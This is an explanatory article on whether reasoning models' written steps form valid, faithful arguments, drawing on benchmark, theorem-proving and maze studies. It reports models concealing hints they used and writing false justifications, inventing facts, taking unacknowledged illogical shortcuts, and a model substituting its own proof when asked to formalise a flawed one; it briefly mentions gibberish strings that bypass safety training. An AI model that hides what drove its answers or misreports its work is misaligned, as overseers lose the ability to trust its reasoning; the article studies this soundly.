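A reasoning model's hidden working counts towards the token limit, so the model can run out of tokens before it answers. The leaderboard has results for several models with both a 10,000-token limit and a larger one, which was 30,000 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40,000 for the others.

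| Model | Right answer, 10,000 / larger | Fully correct, 10,000 / larger | Right answers with clean steps, 10,000 / larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5% / 68.0% | 8.0% / 7.5% | 13% / 11% |
| o3 | 37.0% / 72.0% | 21.0% / 37.0% | 57% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.0% / 73.0% | 4.5% / 9.5% | 38% / 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% / 68.0% | 6.0% / 43.5% | 86% / 64% |
| GPT-5 | 36.5% / 66.5% | 28.0% / 47.0% | 77% / 71% |

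With the small token allowance, 86% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers had clean steps, but it had only 14 right answers. These were probably the easiest problems, since it must have run out of tokens on most of the others. The share fell when the larger allowance let the model finish harder problems. The small allowance also raised o3's share, but only slightly, and o3 is still far ahead of GPT-4o with the larger one.

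More tokens improved some models' arguments much more than others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 each gained 61 percentage points in answer accuracy, but Gemini's share of fully correct solutions rose by 37.5 points and DeepSeek's by only 5. With more tokens, o1 produced a few more right answers but no more fully correct solutions. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't make the written solution sounder unless the model uses the extra tokens to improve the argument.

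DeepSeek's shortfall may be partly due to the judges seeing some of its rough working. With 40,000 tokens, its solutions passed the logical-gap judge 52% of the time, not far behind o3 at 56%, but passed the approximation judge only 20% of the time, against 86.5% for o3. Trial calculations with decimals are common in a model's rough working, which DeepSeek makes public and OpenAI does not. If the text given to the judges included some of that working, DeepSeek lost marks for steps that o3 could take without the judges seeing them.

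Scores from single judges are even harder to interpret. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the approximation judge on every problem, presumably because a response that stops early contains few calculations. The small general model Llama 3.1 8B passed the toy-case judge 90.5% of the time but never passed the logical-gap judge, so it avoided one fault without giving a proper argument.

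### A demanding standard

A solution can fail to be rated "fully correct" on IneqMath without containing an invalid step, or earn that rating with one. The approximation judge is instructed to reject any calculation with rounded values, even when the rounding could not affect the conclusion. One o3-mini solution compares a rounded sum of 2.774 with 1, and no rounding error could change that comparison, although the solution also has a real fault, since it generalises from two examples. The logical-gap judge rejects important steps that lack a justification, even if they follow from what came before. But none of the judges specialises in checking symbolic algebra, which makes up much of an inequality proof.

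The questions may also encourage short cuts. A student choosing between "≤" and "≥" can test a few values and be fairly confident of the answer. The prompt asks for rigour, but a model trained on checkable answers has had far more practice at getting the sign right than at reasoning rigorously. Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy on the leaderboard, 76%, but passed the logical-gap judge on only 14% of problems. However, a terse write-up would produce that low pass rate even if the hidden working were complete.

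Some models can repair their arguments when someone asks. Sheng and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own solutions to 40 of the problems. In one, $a$ and $b$ are positive and add up to 1, and the model has to find the smallest value of

$$\left(a+\tfrac1a\right)^2+\left(b+\tfrac1b\right)^2.$$

o4-mini again relied on symmetry. It added that the second derivative confirmed a minimum, but did not calculate the derivative. In its own review it identified both gaps, and its second version proved that the function curves upwards everywhere, so that the one flat point must be the minimum. The answer, 25/2, was the same both times.

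Such repairs were too rare to change the overall result. Self-criticism raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of fully correct solutions from 43% to 48%, or two more problems out of 40. Supplying the right theorem helped more in a separate test on 200 training problems, where o3-mini gained 11 percentage points. Both results suggest that some of the faults come from what the model wrote down or failed to recall, rather than from an inability to follow the argument.

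All five judges are OpenAI models, so they might favour solutions by other OpenAI models. Such a bias can't explain much of the pattern, since they gave low marks to GPT-4o and o1 and high marks to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Valid steps and useful steps

Logic puzzles give a similar result without the complications of olympiad mathematics. In FineLogic, the strict step-by-step test by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by 19 percentage points in answer accuracy but by only 5.5 points in the share of chains that were fully valid (13.1% against 7.6%). If the chains and the accuracy scores come from the same FLD questions, at most 13% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 17% of R1's had fully valid steps. As with o1, the gain in validity is small in percentage points but proportionally larger than the gain in answers.

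GPT-4o did better on relevance (56.2% against 33.8%), but a chain can fail that test without a logical error. Suppose the Anne puzzle also states that all kind people are patient, and a model writes, "Anne is quiet, so she is kind. She is kind, so she is patient. She is kind, so she is green." All three steps are valid, but no later step uses the conclusion that Anne is patient, so the whole chain counts as irrelevant.

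Exploratory reasoning tends to produce steps that the answer doesn't use. When it isn't yet clear which rule leads to the answer, a model will try several and use only some of the results. Someone working out a proof on paper does the same, then leaves the unused lines out of the final version. Low relevance can therefore be a sign of searching, which developers train reasoning models to do.

Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation for the small Llama model they trained on proofs in English, which beat R1 on validity but rarely wrote a fully relevant chain. They don't apply it to R1, and it may fit less well there because R1 had to set out its steps in a fixed format and had probably done much of its exploring before writing them.

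FineLogic also measures atomicity, which chain (d) lacks because its one step applies two rules. R1 had almost no advantage here, with every step atomic in 5.7% of its chains compared with 4.4% of GPT-4o's. Training on proofs in logical symbols raised the figure for the small Llama from 1.6% to 24.7%, and 35.0% of its chains were fully valid. Training on the same proofs without their unneeded facts hardly changed relevance (16.9% instead of 15.4%) and lowered validity to 21.8%. A model can evidently improve in one of these respects and get worse in another, so a single score for "reasoning quality" would hide such differences.

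### Olympiad proofs

In IneqMath and FineLogic, the model's main task is to produce a short answer. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write full proofs, each worth up to 7 points, and a correct answer without an argument earns little. Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı* reported that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. That year, 67 of the more than 600 human contestants won gold.

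This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view, that reasoning models have learned little besides how to find answers. A model might guess the right answer to a sign question, but guessing doesn't earn full marks for a long proof. On IneqMath, by contrast, o3 was fully correct on only 37% of problems, even with 40,000 tokens. The difference has several possible causes. OpenAI's olympiad model was an unreleased system, and it had to write proofs, whereas o3 had to give a constant or a sign and show its steps.

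Six problems are a small sample, though, and the result describes one model at its best. It doesn't show how often that model writes an invalid step when nobody will grade the proof. It also doesn't measure the difference between reasoning and general models, which would require giving the same problems to a matched general model.

Human marking also becomes harder as the mathematics gets harder. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes a challenge of ten research-level problems by leading experts in their fields, where it is difficult to establish that a proof is correct without expert review. The first reader of a research proof may have neither the model solution nor the marking scheme that an olympiad marker has.

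### Research proofs checked by machine

Lean avoids this problem because a program checks every step of a proof written in its language. OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and followed with ten more results on long-standing problems that summer. Willison (2026) noted that Lean versions of all ten were available. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI explains that the proof shows a fluid's speed can grow without bound even when the outside force on it is smooth. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that the company posted the Lean proof at the same time as the readable one.

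In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of math results, many with Lean proofs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all of the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. Later that month, OpenAI proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a thin needle around, and had been settled only for up to three dimensions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, included a written proof and a Lean version.

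These results are much stronger evidence of valid reasoning than a high score on answers. In the earlier formula for accuracy, $g$ was the rate at which invalid chains reach the right answer anyway. For a Lean proof, $g$ is effectively zero, since Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step. By late 2026, reasoning models could produce very long valid arguments when their proofs had to pass a checker, so the low IneqMath scores of 2025 were not a permanent limit. Even specialised theorem-proving models did badly on those problems at the time. The IneqMath team translated the problems into Lean, and the best such model proved only 14.0% of them in 32 attempts.

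### What a checked proof leaves open

A research result of this kind can involve three separate texts: the model's working, the paper that people read, and the Lean proof. Lean checks only the Lean proof, which establishes that the theorem, as stated in Lean, is true. The paper may still contain errors, and the working may contain many more.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a deliberately wrong proof of a true theorem, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and at $x=0$ the wrong one gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted.

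The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written argument is wrong. This is like reaching a right answer through an invalid chain, except that the "answer" is now a whole proof. It happens because the procedure rewards success in Lean. When the written argument contains an error, the model can repair it or prove the theorem another way, and either proof will pass. The model may also change a correct argument. In another example, it replaced a valid proof about matrices with a different valid proof.

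Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. The Lean version of an estimate involving pressure has a different bound and a different proof. They say only that the Lean proof does not verify all of the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

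The model's working is even further removed from the part that Lean checks. Suppose a proof has 50 lemmas, and a model writes a valid proof of any one of them only 20% of the time. It has practically no chance of proving all 50 on the first try. But if Lean tests each attempt and the model can try every lemma up to 30 times, it completes the whole proof 94% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The finished proof contains no invalid steps, although four in five of the attempts behind it failed. A proof that passes Lean is therefore evidence of what the model and the checker can do together, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how often the model's own steps are valid.

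The number of failures is relevant for the same reason. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems for the October release, which contains 372 groups of results, so most problems apparently yielded nothing the company chose to publish. Willison raised this issue about the ten summer results, for which OpenAI gave the cost of each solution but not the number of unsuccessful attempts. If some of those attempts ended in a confident but invalid proof, a list of successes omits evidence against all-steps validity.

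A valid proof can also be unclear. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, a specialist, complains that a write-up of one result spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the decisive step as though it were obvious. He adds that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. A reader who wants to check the argument without Lean has to work out which steps matter.

Researchers could settle some of this by grading the model's chains of thought, but OpenAI has not published them for the ten summer results. It released a document in which a model reconstructs how each proof was developed, and in October it added ten summaries of how the model had approached selected problems. These may help mathematicians follow the ideas, but they can't show how many of the original steps were valid, because they can leave out mistakes.

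## The view that the written steps should not be read as an argument

Grading a chain of thought step by step assumes that the steps are supposed to lead to the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, reject that assumption. They think that calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking" anthropomorphizes it (describes it in human terms), and they prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They ask whether the text leads to the answer logically or merely makes the right answer more likely to come next, because they consider its resemblance to human thought too hard to determine.

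Kambhampati and colleagues point out that training on checkable answers rewards any chain that ends in a correct answer, even if the text does not mean what it appears to mean. R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, mixed English and Chinese in its working, and DeepSeek did extra training to make the text readable. Kambhampati and colleagues see this extra training as being for the reader's comfort, since the model did not need readable text to find answers.

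They also suggest how text could help without meaning anything to a reader. Everything a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so the working acts as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some added text $A$ such that

$$P(\text{model solves } T \mid T + A) > P(\text{model solves } T \mid T).$$

Training on right answers would then teach the model to write a helpful $A$ for each task. $A$ need not be an argument, or even language. People have found strings of apparent gibberish that make a model ignore its safety training when added to a prompt, so unreadable text can change what a model does. Kambhampati and colleagues call this account speculative.

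On this view, the written steps look like reasoning because models learn from text in which people reason. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the only difference afterwards is that the model's input contains one more word.

Their practical worry is that written steps lead people to trust answers they shouldn't. In an experiment they describe, people judged a model's answers without being able to check them. Those who saw the working, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. In a related study, R1's long traces were the best material for training smaller models, but readers rated them the least interpretable.

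This view applies only to a model's raw working. It doesn't cover the explanation a model writes for its user afterwards, a proof it submits to Lean, or instructions it sends to other software, which that software must be able to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the working can have a readable meaning, but deny that it must. They think any such meaning may be coincidental and come from the training text.

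### A maze solver whose working can be checked exactly

Much of their evidence comes from an experiment by the same group. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They wanted a program to be able to check the models' steps without translating any English. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* had solved it, and the path it found.

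A* keeps an open list of cells it has found and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For each cell it records the distance travelled from the start, $g$, and an estimate of the distance left, $h$, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns to the goal. It explores the open cell with the lowest $g + h$ next. If the start is cell (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the start has $g = 0$ and $h = 1 + 2 = 3$. If the neighbouring cell (1, 4) is free, A* adds it to the open list with $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, and writes the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" in the record. When A* finishes with a cell, it writes a similar line starting with "close".

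The validator reads the model's trace line by line and keeps its own copy of the two lists. It rejects a trace that contains a malformed line, enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or closes a cell that is already closed or was never on the open list. The trace must also reach the goal and produce the same path the model gives as its answer, though the path doesn't have to be the shortest. A single faulty line fails the trace, so this tests all-steps validity.

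Valmeekam and colleagues then repeated the training, but paired each maze and its correct path with the trace of a search through a different maze. This made the trace useless as an argument for that path. The table shows results for training on "Wilson" mazes, which have no loops, and on mazes with randomly placed walls. They trained each model on 500,000 examples.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces: solved | Correct traces: valid among solved | Swapped traces: solved |
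|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Wilson | caves | 0.0% | – | 11.7% |
| Random walls | random walls | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | caves | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

When models were trained on correct traces, between 2% and 19% of their right solutions in these tests followed an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity does not reliably predict a right solution, because if it did, every right solution would have a valid trace. That is a demanding standard, and the figures could equally mean that right solutions usually come with valid traces. Some traces may also have failed because of notation slips, since malformed lines were the most common first error across right and wrong solutions combined.

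The link weakened on harder mazes. A separate model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes of that size, 88% of its correct solutions had valid traces. On mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16%, and 52% of those solutions had valid traces.

More surprisingly, models trained on the swapped traces solved about as many mazes as the other models, and in some tests many more, even though they never produced a valid trace. The traces still helped, because a model trained on Wilson mazes and paths alone solved only 10% of new Wilson mazes. One possible reason is that writing any long text gives a model more computation before it chooses a path. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in one training set, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They infer that it matters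 more for the traces to follow a consistent pattern than to be correct.

Trace length was no better guide to what the model was doing. The group gave the Wilson model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves almost immediately. The model solved five, and in many cases it generated text until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

### What reinforcement learning did to the traces

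Valmeekam and colleagues next trained the models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, rewarding correct answers. The last column is the share of all test mazes that the model solved with a valid trace, which is the product of the other two columns. Each model was tested on the kind of maze it was trained on.

| Model | Solved, before / after | Valid among solved, before / after | Solved with a valid trace, before / after |
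|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% / 89.6% | 97.1% / 98.2% | 78% / 88% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% / 89.1% | 81.1% / 43.4% | 46% / 39% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% / 99.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% / 98.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The random-walls model's answers improved while its steps got worse. The share of mazes it solved rose by 33 percentage points, but the share it solved with a valid trace fell by 7 points. The rate at which invalid chains reach the right answer, $g$ in the earlier formula for accuracy (unrelated to the $g$ in A*), rose from about 20% to 82%. In contrast, nearly all of the Wilson model's new solutions came with valid traces. Rewarding right answers can therefore damage the steps, though it doesn't always, and it did nothing to repair the steps of models that had learned from swapped traces.

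### Whether the steps report what produced the answer

Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that the working describes the model's internal computation. That is a question about faithfulness, not validity.

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of faithfulness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

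Further reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

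An unfaithful chain of this kind can still be valid. If the hint is right, a model can follow it and still write a sound argument for the answer, so the hint study provides little evidence about validity in those cases. If the hint is wrong, no sound argument for the answer exists, so a chain that argues for it must contain a false statement or an invalid step.

Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the chain might have to include the real reasons for its answer. The percentages also depend on how strictly one judges whether a chain discloses the use of a hint, so they are best treated as rough.

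In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful chains without planting hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was leaning towards "no" and finding reasons for it.

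Across 4,834 such pairs, GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in 13.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 1.84% with thinking off and 0.04% with a small thinking budget, and DeepSeek-R1 in 0.37%. Reasoning models were more consistent on this test, although Claude became slightly less so with a much larger thinking budget. With the larger budget, it sometimes made up facts to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

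### Illogical shortcuts in right answers

In the second half of the same study, which covers validity as well as faithfulness, Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American university mathematics competition. They searched solutions that reached the right answer for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", which are unacknowledged and clearly invalid jumps in reasoning. One problem was to find the whole numbers $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, gave the right answer, $n = 1$. But it tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards.

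A model judge flagged suspicious steps, and the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. The table shows how many correct answers had a confirmed shortcut.

| Developer | General model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off: 13 of 69 (19%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on: 5 of 114 (4%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 3 of 79 (4%) | DeepSeek-R1: 2 of 172 (1%) |
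| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 10 of 51 (20%) | QwQ-32B Preview: 1 of 105 (1%) |

This is some of the best evidence that reasoning models argue more validly, because Anthropic's two entries are the same model and DeepSeek's share a base model. The reasoning models also solved more problems, presumably including harder ones, where models are more likely to take shortcuts. DeepSeek's counts are too small to show much by themselves. The true rates are probably higher for every model, since people reviewed only what the judge had flagged. When Arcuschin and colleagues used a newer judge without human review, it flagged 10% of R1's right answers and 28% of V3's. The reasoning model still did better in all three pairs.

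Arcuschin and colleagues also asked whether models could recognize their own shortcuts. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, labeled a step illogical in all 13 of its solutions with a confirmed shortcut. They take this as a sign that the model is aware of its errors. But it also labeled a step illogical in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, where people had confirmed no shortcut, so it may label steps illogical too readily.

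### Removing a step

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tests models by removing one sentence of a chain at a time and asking the model for the answer again. On school arithmetic, removing a sentence changed the answer 4% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, and 91% to 93% of the time for two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The figure varied widely among reasoning models and was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode.

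The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they say Grok-4's reasoning mode lacks. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, so they inferred this from the model's behaviour, which means Grok-4 is not independent support for their explanation. The two R1 models also fit the explanation poorly, because they learned by imitating R1's text rather than through reinforcement learning.

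The high score for o4-mini is also suspect. In a companion test, the model sees a film review and a single sentence from its own chain, and must again classify the review as positive or negative. It repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, when random guessing would have matched it about half the time. Most likely, many of its replies were blank or unreadable and the grading program counted them as changed answers, which would inflate the step-removal score in the same way. The R1 models may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they repeated their original arithmetic answers from one sentence only about 6% of the time. The gap between reasoning and general models may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

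A low score is ambiguous as well. If someone deletes "Anne is kind" from chain (a), a model with the puzzle still in its prompt can easily work out the missing step, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignores what it has written.

### Do the maze results apply to large models?

When a model is trained only on mazes, its training data contains no arguments, and the A* traces it learns from are sequences drawn from 944 possible symbols. Large models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which conclusions are usually related to the reasons before them, so the content of their written steps might matter more.

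Valmeekam and colleagues' own follow-up experiment gives this objection some support. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written out in English.

| Training | Wilson mazes | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
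| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped traces solved far more mazes than the untrained model. But it did no better than the model trained on paths alone, so the swapped traces contributed nothing. Training on correct traces added 21 points on the long-corridor mazes, and every correct solution there came with a valid trace. The content of the traces therefore mattered for this model, at least on mazes fairly similar to those in its training. On caves, training on correct traces gave worse results than training without traces, and only a third of the resulting model's correct solutions came with a valid trace.

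Other evidence from pretrained models supports the opposite conclusion. Kambhampati and colleagues cite their group's work on question answering, in which Llama and Qwen models did better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. They also predict that any readable meaning a model learns from human text could fade as developers train it further on right answers. The random-walls model's falling validity shows how this could happen, but nobody has shown a comparable drop in a large model.

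### Editing the working

If the written steps were only decoration, changing them would not affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains that had reached the right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small general model, then gave a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school arithmetic, 22% on a broad set of exam questions and 41% on harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of edit differed between these sets, so it is fairer to compare only the edits that changed a number. Those edits led to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on the school problems but 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. The model apparently depends on its written steps when it can't easily solve the problem without them.

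*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) explains why the easy problems don't show whether a model relies on its chain of thought. If the model does almost as well from the question alone, its answer will survive damage to the chain, even if it normally relies on the chain. The same limitation applies to tests that remove steps and to much of the evidence that the written steps don't affect the answer.

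Jia and Mu found that errors spread less in a small model trained on R1's output. The model might have ignored the altered step, or it might have detected the error and corrected it. Only the second would mean that it was using the text as an argument. The two are difficult to tell apart, as the share of Gemma's recoveries counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% across four judging prompts.

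von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models in a similar way. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, then sampled eight continuations each time. In most settings the models nearly always recovered. They didn't simply carry on as before, however. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the working, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" tended to accompany a recovery. This suggests that the models were responding to what the text said.

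One result from von Recum and colleagues fits the sceptics' account better. Rewording the written steps without changing their meaning shortened them and lowered accuracy. If the models used only the logical content, accuracy should not have fallen. The rewording also removed many expressions of doubt, which they think help a model catch its mistakes. Although "Wait" is not a premise, it can prompt a model to write a correction that serves as one.

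### Whether a reader can still use the argument

A valid chain can be useful even if it is unfaithful, just as a proof can be valid regardless of how its author came to believe the theorem. Chain (a) shows a reader that Anne is green even if the model did not rely on it.

Kambhampati and colleagues prefer that people or programs verify the solution directly. This works for a maze, where anyone can check whether the path hits a wall, but not for an answer of "yes", which contains nothing to inspect. To check that answer, a reader needs an argument, and the model's chain may be the only one available.

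Arcuschin and colleagues take a middle position, considering a chain more useful for spotting bad reasoning than for certifying that an answer is right, because it may leave out something that influenced the model. In a deductive argument, if the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true whatever the model left out. But omissions can matter in inductive reasoning. For example, if a model recommends one of two job applicants and doesn't mention a hint in the prompt about which to choose, its stated reasons may all be true and still give a misleading picture of the case.

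Either way, the written steps are useful as an argument only to someone who checks them. The people in the false-trust experiment could not check the answers, and the steps made wrong answers more convincing to them.

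## Does rewarding right answers make the steps valid?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only the answer, so it can make the steps more valid only indirectly. If valid chains reach the right answer more often than invalid ones, they also earn the reward more often, so training should favour them. The view that reasoning models argue more validly depends on this effect being strong. Those who think the gain is mainly in answers expect it to be weak, and sceptics doubt that the written steps have to work as an argument at all.

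### Why the reward should favour valid chains

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this expectation into a theorem about GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. Response $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates the response's advantage, which is its reward relative to the group average:

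$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Let $p$ be the share of chains that are valid, $\alpha$ the probability that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for an invalid chain. In the earlier formula for accuracy, $\beta$ was written as $g$ and $\alpha$ was assumed to be 1. Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha > \beta$, and that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Their definition of a "correct" chain is stricter than validity because the chain must also be complete.

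The mean reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta.$$

A valid chain earns $\alpha$ on average and an invalid one earns $\beta$. Subtracting the mean from each gives

$$\alpha - \mu = (1-p)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \beta - \mu = -p(\alpha-\beta),$$

and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the expected advantages:

$$E[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} > 0, \qquad E[A \mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} < 0.$$

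Suppose that 30% of chains are valid ($p = 0.3$), that valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.9$) and that invalid ones do so 40% of the time ($\beta = 0.4$). The mean reward is $\mu = 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55$. Because rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)} \approx 0.50$. The expected advantage is about +0.70 for a valid chain and −0.30 for an invalid one, so training should raise the share of valid chains.

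This effect could compound under a cruder training method that keeps only the responses with right answers and trains the model to reproduce them. Of every 100 responses, it would keep 27 valid and 28 invalid ones, so the valid share would rise from 30% to 49%. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same, the share would reach 68% after a second round and 83% after a third.

### Lucky chains earn the same reward

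The theorem is about averages. In the example, any response with a right answer has an advantage of about +0.90, even if its chain is invalid, and any response with a wrong answer has an advantage of −1.11. More than half of the right answers come from invalid chains, and training makes all of those chains more likely. Invalid chains become less likely overall only because most of them end in a wrong answer.

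The effect therefore shrinks as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$. This table keeps $p$ at 0.3 and $\alpha$ at 0.9.

| $\beta$ | Expected advantage, valid chain | Expected advantage, invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

In the last row, a shortcut gets the right answer more often than reasoning does, so training makes valid chains rarer. True-or-false puzzles carry this risk because guessing alone gives a $\beta$ of 0.5, and any pattern in the answers raises it. On PrOntoQA-OOD, always answering "true" gives a $\beta$ of 1.

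For multiple-choice questions, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split $\beta$ into two parts:

$$\beta = (1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is how strongly the model leans towards the right option despite its bad reasoning. Adding options reduces only the guessing part, so $s$ stays high if the wrong options are easy to rule out. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions and then gave it a ten-option test. It scored 47.0% when the wrong option in training had been the most tempting one available, and 39.9% when it had been the least tempting. They measured answers, so this is only indirect evidence about the steps.

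Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, as the model stops using spurious patterns of reasoning. But the reward could also raise $\beta$, because some invalid chains are more likely than others to end in a right answer. Suppose half of the invalid chains in the example use a shortcut that is right 80% of the time, and the other half are never right. The average $\beta$ is still 0.4, so the theorem gives the same figures as before. The shortcut has an expected advantage of +0.50, because 80% is well above the group's average of 55%. If training keeps only the right answers, the chains that are never right disappear after one round and $\beta$ rises to 0.8. The next round then raises the valid share from 49% to only 52%, instead of the 68% it would reach if $\beta$ had stayed at 0.4. Something similar may have happened in the maze experiment with random walls, where invalid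 traces became much more likely to end in a right answer.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from a model's earlier training can happen to produce right answers, and that the reward may then reinforce bad chains of thought. They also say that the theorem covers only the training questions and doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

### What many attempts reveal

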